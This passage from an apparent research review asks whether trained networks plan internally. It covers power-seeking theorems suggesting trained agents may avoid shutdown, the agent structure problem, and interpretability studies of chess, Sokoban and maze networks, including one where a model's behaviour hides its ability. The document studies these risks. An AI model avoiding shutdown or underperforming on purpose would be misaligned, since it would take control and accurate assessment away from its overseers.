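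Turner has become a critic of this style of argument too. According to a footnote in the 2022 paper, reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce networks that try to get reward. Reward changes a network during training, but the network may not pursue reward in new situations. Turner later joked about being an expert on irrelevant counting arguments, having written two papers of them. Counting functions can give bad predictions. For example, nearly all the functions that fit 992 four-digit addition problems give wrong answers to other problems, but networks trained on those 992 can still learn to add. Counting network settings, as in the volume argument, might work better, but it is much harder.

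Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only goals that are compatible with training. They assume that the agent learns a goal, meaning internal representations of outcomes it favours and disfavours, and that every compatible goal is equally likely. They show that one can retarget the agent away from shutdown without changing the rewards it received in training, so it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This brings the argument closer to real training, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that compatible goals are equally likely, and the argument now has a premise about the agent's internals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the power-seeking theorems as results about tendencies across possible goals, and calls it an open question whether the most advanced models represent shutdown as undesirable.

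To connect their theorem to real systems, Turner and Tadepalli explicitly speculate that highly trained agents may optimise internally represented goals, as Hubinger and colleagues describe, and that different rewards would instil different goals. Their theorem doesn't assume search, but something like it is part of their reason for expecting the theorem to matter.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

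*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from competence instead of counting goals. It defines a world model as an estimate of $p$, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, for every such combination.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can see the whole state. The agent takes in a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

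The assumption about competence is a limit on regret, which here means how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. If $\delta=0.1$ and no agent could succeed more than half the time, this one must succeed at least 45% of the time. The theorem states that anyone who can query such an agent can compute an estimate $\hat p$ of each probability $p$ with

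$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If the true probability is 0.3 and $\delta=0.1$, the estimate is off by at most 0.07 when $n=101$ and at most 0.007 when $n=10{,}001$.

The recovery method amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 30% of the time, and the door then swings shut. The robot's goal is to push ten times and have the door open either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, and its first move commits it to one of the two. At $r=2$, the better bet is "more than 2", with a 62% chance, and at $r=3$ it is "at most 3", with a 65% chance. An observer who raises $r$ one step at a time sees an optimal robot switch bets at 3, and infers that the door opens about three times in ten. If the robot is imperfect, this estimate is less precise.

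Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth, their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, the error bound for $\delta=0.1$ and $n=101$ is about 0.005, five times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the competence assumption while knowing almost nothing about a rare accident.

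There is also an exception for short-sighted agents, whose goals must all come true immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work. It would press the same button whether the two available buttons worked 60% and 50% of the time or 99% and 1%.

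### Why a world model is not yet a search

Richens and colleagues state that the theorem proves that a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The robot at the sticky door could pass the test with a stored rule, "bet on 'at most' whenever $r$ is 3 or more", without working anything out when it chooses. The 64-entry table sends a piece on a1 upwards when the goal is c1. Someone who knew that the table always gave shortest routes could infer a wall at b1, so the table encodes part of the map even though it doesn't search.

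A compact set of rules might cover every deep goal, though no table could. The proof recovers each probability from the agent's behaviour on a small set of simple goals, so it can't show how the agent handles other goals.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that for deterministic agents that see the whole state, goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough, which greatly reduces the range of goals the agent has to handle.

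The proof for partly hidden environments clearly separates knowledge from planning. An optimal agent can make one informed choice about which bet to take, then move at random forever. Because the environment is finite and there is no deadline, it will eventually reach the right state as often as it needs to. It may achieve its goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if agents also had to be quick. Speed matters for most real tasks, and moving at random would be hopeless for running a company or evading a security team.

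Risk arguments like Carlsmith's require a planner with a world model, and the theorem makes the world model easier to accept. If a system is competent at enough long tasks, its behaviour encodes a good deal about how its surroundings work. The theorem does not show whether the system uses that information to choose its actions.

### Whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure

The missing step is known as the agent structure problem, the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. According to *Agent structure problem*, a page by the research group Dovetail, Scott Garrabrant wrote about the idea in 2019, and Wentworth later made it better known and offered a bounty for progress.

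Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) divides agent structure into three parts: a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values that selects among those results. Dovetail's *Ideal agent* similarly uses "utility maximiser" only for an algorithm that maximises utility by construction. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by contrast, concerns only the pattern of an agent's choices.

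Altair proposes running every policy in a wide range of environments and discarding the ones that do badly. The range has to be wide, since a simple rule like following the wall can do well in a narrow one. Giant lookup tables would survive this filter, so Altair also limits the length of a policy's description. Let $t$ be the running time, $\varepsilon$ the largest allowed shortfall from ideal performance, and $\ell$ the maximum length. The hoped-for theorem would provide a function $g$ such that every remaining policy $\pi$ satisfies

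$$\text{agent structure}(\pi)\ \ge\ g(t,\varepsilon,\ell),$$

with $g$ increasing as the policies run for longer, perform better and get shorter. Someone who knew a model's size, running time and performance could then work out the minimum amount of agent structure it must have. The length limit can't be too strict, though, or it would exclude the agents as well.

Most of the terms in this claim, including "agent structure", have no precise definition, so it is not yet a conjecture. Altair would find a disproof as exciting as a proof. In the comments on *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem*, Wentworth says a disproof should show that nothing basically like the claim is true, so a counterexample that works only under very specific conditions wouldn't be enough. This standard is reasonable for an idea at such an early stage, but it also makes the idea easy to rescue by adding conditions.

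*Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* proves a much more limited result. It models policies as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states, and shows that policies meeting certain robustness criteria must share a structural feature. The proof lets us infer structure from behaviour, but it doesn't establish that such policies plan.

Dovetail cares about structure because it should tell us more about how a system will behave in new situations. *Behavior versus structure* argues that agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not carry over to others, whereas agent-like structure guarantees that it will. *Agents are dangerous* adds that an agent with general-purpose search can aim for anything its world model can represent. If so, the theorem by Richens and colleagues makes search more worrying, since a competent system would already have much of the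 knowledge that a search could use. But the same page calls it "very unclear" what follows when a system has only approximately the structure of an agent, which is probably the most we could expect of a trained network.

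## Experiments on chess networks

The theorems do not settle whether a capable system plans, and chess is a good place to look for evidence. Strong human players calculate ahead, programmers can write programs that do the same, and some neural networks now play very well while choosing each move in a single forward pass.

### Search compressed into a network

Most of the experiments study Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Leela's network takes in a position and has two main outputs. The policy gives every legal move a probability, and the value estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In normal use, a program outside the network uses both to run a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*,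 at each position in the tree the search follows the move $a$ with the largest

$$Q_a+c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}.$$

Here $Q_a$ is the average result the search has found after move $a$, $P_a$ is the policy's probability for that move, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $n$ is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The parameter $c$ sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the value output scores it, and the search uses that score to update the average for every move that led there.

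Leela trains on games of self-play, and its policy learns to predict the share of visits the search gave each move. If the search spent 600 of 800 visits on a knight move, the target for that move is 75%. The network is therefore an amortised optimiser trained on the output of a direct one. It can then pick moves without the external search, so any remaining search must happen inside the forward pass.

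Other networks have learned from a different kind of search. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on positions from 10 million online games. The chess program Stockfish had labelled each position after searching for about 1.5 seconds. The transformer reached roughly grandmaster level with no search outside the network. Leela's network is at least as strong. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues report in *Chessformer* (2026) that Leela's current transformer design added more than 100 rating points to the full program, which has since won tournaments against Stockfish.

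Playing strength alone can't settle whether such a network contains search, as Hobbhahn and colleagues noted about AlphaGo Zero.

### The third move of a winning line

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found the first strong evidence of calculation, reported in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied a Leela network that had learned from an earlier network's search results. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move, the third in the line (counting each player's turn as one move).

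They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line. They discarded puzzles that a weaker Leela network could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough for those, and puzzles that the stronger network got wrong, since there was no reason to expect it to represent the winning line. This left about 22,500 puzzles. The results therefore cover hard tactical positions, and how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play remains unknown.

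The first test was activation patching. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues altered the board slightly, for example by removing one piece, in a way that changed the strong network's preferred move but hardly affected the weak network. Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could copy activations from the altered run into the original run one square at a time.

In a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, patching the third move's destination square lowered the log odds of the correct move (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability) by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take 50% down to about 37%.

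The second test involved attention heads, components that carry information between squares. One head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Jenner and colleagues set to zero the single number that controls this transfer, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had much less effect.

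Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Of the network's 360 heads, 78 follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In the example, a rook on h4 would attack the king, so the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of h4. Blocking the heads that matched the moving piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, but blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

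A probe trained to predict the third move's destination from the network's activations was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The patching and ablation results show that the network also uses this information.

A probe could find the rook's destination even if the network had merely learned a pattern, such as "sacrifice the knight if a rook can then reach the h-file", because the destination would matter to that rule too. But the same few heads matter across thousands of different positions, which a collection of unrelated patterns wouldn't explain. It is less clear how general this mechanism is, because the results are weaker on puzzles in which the opponent doesn't capture on the square of the first move. Puzzles with such a capture, usually because of a sacrifice, make up 83% of the selected set, compared with 47% of the original one.

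### Longer lines and alternative lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested the same network on longer lines. Patching the destination of the fifth move affected the network's choice of first move in most types of puzzle. A probe could also find the destination of the seventh move, though with low accuracy, and Cruz thinks this is near the network's limit.

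Attention head L12H12 carried information back from the fifth and seventh moves as well as the third. This depended on which moves shared a square and hardly on how far ahead they were, so a separate memorized rule for each distance is unlikely. But L12H12 mattered more in lines ending in checkmate, while a different head mattered more in other lines. These mixed results fit Hobbhahn and colleagues' expectation of heuristics that borrow elements of search at least as well as they fit Wentworth's reusable search module.

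An ordinary chess search depends on finding the opponent's best reply to each move, but neither study found that patching the opponent's destination square had much effect by itself. Probes could still recover the opponent's moves from the activations. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

They had also followed only one line of moves in each puzzle, and said they hadn't tested whether the network compares several lines, which one might call search. Cruz looked for such comparisons in 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other.

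This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along both lines, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so if looking ahead along each line only raises the score of that line's first move, disrupting one line will make the other's first move more probable without any comparison.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in BT4, a newer Leela network. They broke its activations into features, patterns that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". For each of the network's two top-ranked moves, they listed the 100 most influential features. On average, only 7% of the combined features appeared on both lists, although chance alone would give 0.2%. Switching off a feature on one list mostly affected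 later features on the same list.

So the network appears to work on candidate moves largely in parallel. But its output step encourages this separation by scoring each move using only the activations on its starting and destination squares. A network that judged every move by heuristics could also have separate pathways. None of these experiments shows the network following several lines of play to their ends and choosing between them by the results. Cruz concedes that the findings can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. They also don't establish that the network is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which would require an internally represented objective that ranks the options.

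### Winning moves that the last layers drop

Even if a network looks ahead, its output may not follow the result. In a study first released in August 2025 and since revised, Sandmann and colleagues examined the network that Jenner and colleagues had used. They adapted a technique called the logit lens, which skips the later layers and applies the output step directly to the activations after an earlier one. This gives a complete set of move probabilities for every layer, so each layer can be used to play chess.

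They held a tournament between these versions of the network, with each always playing its top move:

| Layers completed (of 15) | Rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 351 |
| 1 | 609 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1082 |
| 12 | 1117 |
| 13 | 1356 |
| 14 | 1670 |
| 15 | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly at first, barely changes through the middle layers, and then rises sharply. The usual rating formula predicts that the full network would score about 97% against the version that stops one layer earlier. The ranking of moves in the middle layers has almost nothing in common with the final ranking, so the later layers do more than strengthen an early preference.

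In many puzzles, however, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output chose a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them and 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the full network could finish the winning line once the first move had been played, meaning that it gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the moves before it.

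Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. However, in 97% of cases the network's value output gives better winning chances after the correct move than after the move the network plays.

A layer might rank the right move first for a bad reason. For example, the early layers favour greedy captures, and 78% of the forgotten solutions are captures. To check whether look-ahead was involved, Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three tests from the 2024 study. The third move's destination was again unusually important, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Setting the one number in L12H12 to zero again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5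 in over 10% of puzzles.

They also looked at the puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. Setting that same number to zero knocked the correct move out of first place in 30% of these puzzles, so in at least those cases it ranked first because of look-ahead. It is less clear how many of the other forgotten solutions depended on look-ahead.

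### A preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues think that a learned preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead. ("Safe" here means things like protecting one's king.) To measure this, they took scores for concepts such as king safety from an old version of Stockfish. If a move $m$ changes concept $c$ by $\Delta c_m$, and layer $\ell$ gives the move probability $\pi_\ell(m)$, the layer's preference for the concept is

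$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m.$$

For example, if a layer gives 60% to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that lowers it by 10, its preference for king safety is $12-4=8$. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

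Next, they used positions from ordinary games to find the direction in the activations that most affected each preference, and steered the network along it. The best setting reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats just before the last layer. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, far more than steering in random directions did. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

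This shows that a preference for safety can change the network's decision, but the figure probably overstates how much of the forgetting that preference explains. Most of these puzzles reward a sacrifice, so almost any push towards aggressive play should help. In the general set, the steering also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so in those cases it can't have been recovering a dropped answer. It corrected the network's answers to 519 puzzles in that set but made its answers to 129 others wrong.

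Lin and colleagues found a similar case in BT4. White can give checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network assigns that move a probability of 29%, compared with 36% for a pawn capture. Switching off a feature that detects one of White's own pawns, unrelated to the checkmate, raises the queen move to 91%. They attribute the move's low initial probability to the network giving defence too much weight. The result covers a single position, but it comes from a different network and a different method.

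Sandmann and colleagues tested whether training had simply rewarded safe moves. They ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles to work out what the training target would have been. On average, the target gave the correct move a probability of 93%. These positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, training would have rewarded the solution. A preference for safe moves that works well in ordinary games seems to have carried over to unusual positions where it does harm.

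Given enough time, the outer tree search finds most of the forgotten moves, but it takes longer with the final layer's probabilities than with those from one layer earlier. On puzzles that the network already solves, though, the final layer's probabilities help the search.

### What each side can take from this

The network learned to look ahead, though nobody programmed it to and it only had to predict how a search would distribute its visits. This gives some support to people who expect training to produce search. But the case is favourable to their view, because the training data came from a search and looking ahead is unusually useful in chess.

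People who expect heuristics can point out that a general preference can override a calculated checkmate. Finding look-ahead in a network is therefore not enough to predict what it will do. This is also a problem for Wentworth's plan to retarget a model's search, which the previous experiments might otherwise encourage. Even if engineers gave the search a new target, later layers could replace its results with outputs closer to the model's old behavior.

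The override isn't necessarily reassuring about dangerous models, since a fairly simple intervention restored most of the dropped moves. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between ability and behaviour in Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. The study used positions where Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every rating. Retraining only the output layer raised Maia-2's accuracy in finding the best move at the lowest ratings from 14% to 83%. A test of only its low-rating moves would therefore have badly underestimated what it could do.

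### Giving the network a different goal

No published experiment seems to have given a chess network's internal look-ahead a goal other than winning. A programmer could fairly easily give the outer tree search a new goal by changing how it scores positions. But the policy network learned only from searches for winning moves, so the goal was never one of its inputs. Its shortcuts may also be as specific to winning as Stockfish's are in the example about keeping pawns.

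Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, came close to testing a chess network with a different goal. They trained a network by Ruoss and colleagues' method and had it play a variant called Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. In ordinary chess the network came third of six against deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish. In Horde it came last. It won some games as Black (76 of 250 according to the paper's text, though the results table implies 45), but capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess too, so it could have won those games by playing as it had learned to in ordinary chess. The researchers also changed nothing inside the network, so they were testing whether it would adapt to a new goal by itself.

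Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, changed the activations of three chess networks related to Maia-2 to steer them towards tactics such as forks, where one piece attacks two others at once. This made the networks more likely to choose the correct moves in puzzles about those tactics. Those moves were also the winning ones, so the goal stayed the same. By contrast, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, could redirect a maze-running network by changing a single activation.

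A more direct chess experiment would use positions where winning requires a different line from some other goal, such as keeping as many pawns as possible. Researchers would change one component and check whether the first move and the internally represented third move both switched to the new line. If only the first move changed, they might have altered a late preference, as Sandmann and colleagues did, without changing the look-ahead's goal of winning.

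## Experiments on Sokoban and maze networks

The chess networks learned from the output of a search, so it is not very surprising that they look ahead. The puzzle game Sokoban is a harder test, because researchers have trained networks on it using only rewards. They have also described one of these networks' planning in much more detail than anyone has for a chess network.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner that isn't a target is stuck, and the level becomes impossible.

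### A network that benefits from extra time

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban levels with four boxes. They gave it no planning algorithm and no model of how moves change the board. The network has three layers with a memory, and it runs the full stack three times before each move, in passes called "ticks". It therefore does nine layers of computation in sequence per move, and its memory carries over to the next move.

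Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and make good use of extra time. Their network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 84% for a design that had simulated futures built into it. The network's performance fell by only 3.5% when levels had seven boxes instead of four. On harder levels, making it stand still for up to ten steps before its first move improved its results by about 5%.

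*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a network of the same design sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra computation. The paper also showed that training encourages this behavior.

These results are suggestive, but a set of heuristics that gradually improves a first guess would also benefit from more time.

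### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore examined the agent's internals. On their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for each.

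The network's memory has the same layout as the board, so each square has its own activations. Probes that used one square's activations did far better than probes that used the visible contents of the same part of the board. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with flaws such as a missing arrow.

When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the predicted paths also improved over the 15 extra ticks. In some levels, the network seemed to form a short route that was blocked and then replace it with a longer one, or to switch which box would go to which target. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, but this evidence is weaker because it comes from individual examples.

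The interventions are more convincing. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and an arrow pointing onto the first square of the long one. With these edits in the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. In another 200 levels, where a box had two routes to its target, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The edits marked only the beginning of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest.

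In all these cases, though, the agent still got the boxes onto the targets, so the edits changed only how it reached its goal.

### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced the planning process to particular weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025, since revised). Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. Of these 96 channels, 59 are path channels, which store planned moves. For example, a high number for a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

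Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover later ones. This lets the network plan to push one box to the right across a square and later push another box down across the same square. After the first push, the representation of the second push moves from a long-term channel to a short-term one.

To check that these channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps, but let them recompute what they could from the current board. This cut the share of levels solved by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 11%, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels, by 41%.

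The network builds its paths using kernels, which are small sets of weights that compute a new value for a square from the squares around it. Each kernel works the same way everywhere on the board. The process has four parts:

1. Some kernels detect boxes and targets, and mark possible first moves beside the boxes and last moves beside the targets.
2. Extension kernels lengthen these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than the ones for turning, so a path turns only when it can't continue.
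3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path. The extension kernels can also carry negative values back along the path and erase it, so that another path can grow.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

Suppose a box is in column 1 of an open row and its target is in column 7. The finished plan needs a "right" arrow in each of columns 1 to 6. The network starts one path in column 1 and another in column 6. After one extension each, they cover columns 1–2 and 5–6, and after two they meet. Growing the path from the box alone would take five extensions.

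Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by changing values and connections inside the network. In one large level, the path growing back from the target passed a turning and ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back along the path, and the network took the turning instead. When the researchers made the value at the wall positive, the plan went straight through the wall. In similar situations drawn from 512 levels, this edit prevented a path from fading in 85% of cases in long-term channels, but only 49% in short-term ones, where negative values have other uses. In another level, with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes in the plan.

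They also used their account to fix a failure. The network, trained on 10×10 boards, failed on zigzag levels larger than 15×15 because paths faded as they got longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25×25. This is good evidence that they understood the mechanism, since they changed only the weights identified in their explanation. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

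### Between a search algorithm and a set of rules

Taufeeque and colleagues list four things that any search algorithm needs, and the network has a version of each.

| Component | A* on the small grid | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of states | Squares reached so far, with routes to them | Arrows for boxes and agent, laid over the board |
| Knowledge of what moves do | Supplied by the programmer | Learned extension kernels, with negative values at obstacles |
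| What to explore next | The route with the smallest $g+h$ | Many paths at once, straight ahead before turning |
| How to choose a plan | The shortest complete route | The strongest path, usually the first to connect |

The result resembles the lookup table for the small grid, with an arrow on each square, but the network computes new arrows for every level. Bush and colleagues give examples where it adapts its plan when walls appear or disappear partway through, which the table could not do.

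So the network does search, since it evaluates possible moves in light of where the boxes have to go, and it does this with a set of local rules, one in each kernel. This is fairly close to what Hobbhahn and colleagues predicted, although the rules fit together more neatly than they expected. But Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels, and they don't know what determines when the network switches between boxes. Moving the agent by a single square can also change the plan for no apparent reason.

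The researchers also claim to have found a mesa-optimizer, with a planning process and a learned value function that differs slightly from the training reward. Training penalized the agent 0.1 points for every step, but the strength of a path in the network doesn't reflect its length. The network usually picks short paths only because they connect sooner. To show this, the researchers started the network with two partly built paths, each two squares short of the target. It chose the 13-square path over the 7-square one because the longer path reached the target with a stronger signal.

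Whether this meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented objective". The same numbers record the plan and determine which plan is chosen, so there is no separate objective that scores the options. This seems closer to Carlsmith's messy goal-directedness than to a planner that stores its goal in a separate component.

The network's search isn't general-purpose in Wentworth's sense either. It accepts any arrangement of targets, which is a wide class of goals within Sokoban, but its kernels encode how boxes and the agent move in this one game. It has separate extension kernels for getting boxes to targets and for getting the agent to boxes. Both are pathfinding problems, and Wentworth would expect a general procedure to handle both. However, his argument was about networks trained on varied tasks, and this one was trained on a single game.

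### Moving the cheese

The Sokoban experiments changed the network's plans but not its goal. Mini and colleagues tried to change the goal of a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the 5×5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

Mini and colleagues used three distances in each maze to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Their predictions were 82% accurate, compared with 71% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for the walking distance. A planner that only compared the lengths of routes would ignore the straight-line distance, so seeing cheese nearby probably triggers the pursuit of it.

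About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. The swap changed the mouse's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

The researchers could also set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a chosen location, and the mouse would often go there. They measured success by the average probability per step that the network gave to the direct path to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes, this was 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder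 to target.

These results partly support Wentworth's idea of retargeting a trained network by changing its internals. But the edits didn't remove the network's tendency to head for the corner, and engineers who redirected one goal of a more capable system might likewise leave others unchanged. The experiments also don't show how the network navigates to the cheese, so they don't settle whether training on random mazes produces search, as Vendrov thought it might.

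### Climbing a tree in one forward pass

Unlike the Sokoban network, the transformers behind most language models can't loop within a forward pass. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) showed how a small transformer finds paths without looping. They trained a six-layer model on branching trees of 16 numbered nodes. The model receives a shuffled list of a tree's connections, a starting node at the root and a goal at the tip of a branch, and has to write out the path between them. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

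The transformer works backwards from the goal. Suppose node 7 leads to 3 and 9, node 3 leads to 5 and 12, and the goal is 12. The first layer stores each connection in a convenient form. In the second layer, an attention head looks up which node leads to 12 and finds 3. In the third, another head looks up which node leads to 3 and finds 7, where the path starts, so the next node to write is 3.

With six layers, this method covers paths of up to five steps. The transformer has no loops, so it had to learn the same kind of lookup separately in each layer. For longer paths, it also climbs from other nodes in parallel, stores the results at input positions it doesn't otherwise need, and joins the pieces that overlap. Replacing these stored pieces with ones from other trees had little effect on paths of up to five steps but a large effect on longer ones. When these methods aren't enough, the transformer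 uses a heuristic that favours neighbouring nodes that aren't dead ends.

The same network thus uses an algorithm where it can and a rule of thumb otherwise. Its algorithm is a weak example of search because each node has only one parent, so climbing towards the root never involves choosing between alternatives.

The five-step limit also applies only within a single forward pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a single-layer transformer that can climb from the goal to the root by outputting one node at a time, because each output becomes an input for the next step.

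### Othello by local rules

An eight-layer transformer trained on the board game Othello is quite different inside. It receives a list of moves and predicts which moves are legal next. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own, and the trapped pieces then change colour. To predict legal moves, the network first computes what is on each square.

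*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found that the network uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For instance, if a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct it. Of the 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, neurons in three of the layers detect 75% almost perfectly. Neurons in the last layer mostly lower the probability of moves, and removing one raised the probability of its move by 15% on average.

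Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how much of the network works like this. They tried to predict each neuron's activation using a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. Replacing the activations of well-predicted neurons with the trees' predictions barely affected the network's accuracy, while removing those neurons did serious damage. The remaining neurons probably take part in computations that short rules can't capture.

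This is good evidence that training can produce a large bundle of heuristics, but it is little evidence about whether networks need search to plan. The training games consisted of random legal moves, so planning ahead would not have helped the network during training.

The design of the networks probably explains part of the contrast with Sokoban. One commenter on the interim report pointed out that the obvious way to work out the board state takes up to 60 steps, one for each move, and the Othello transformer has only eight layers. In the Sokoban network, each kernel applies to every square at every tick, so a rule learned in one place works everywhere. The Othello network has to learn its rules separately for each part of the board.

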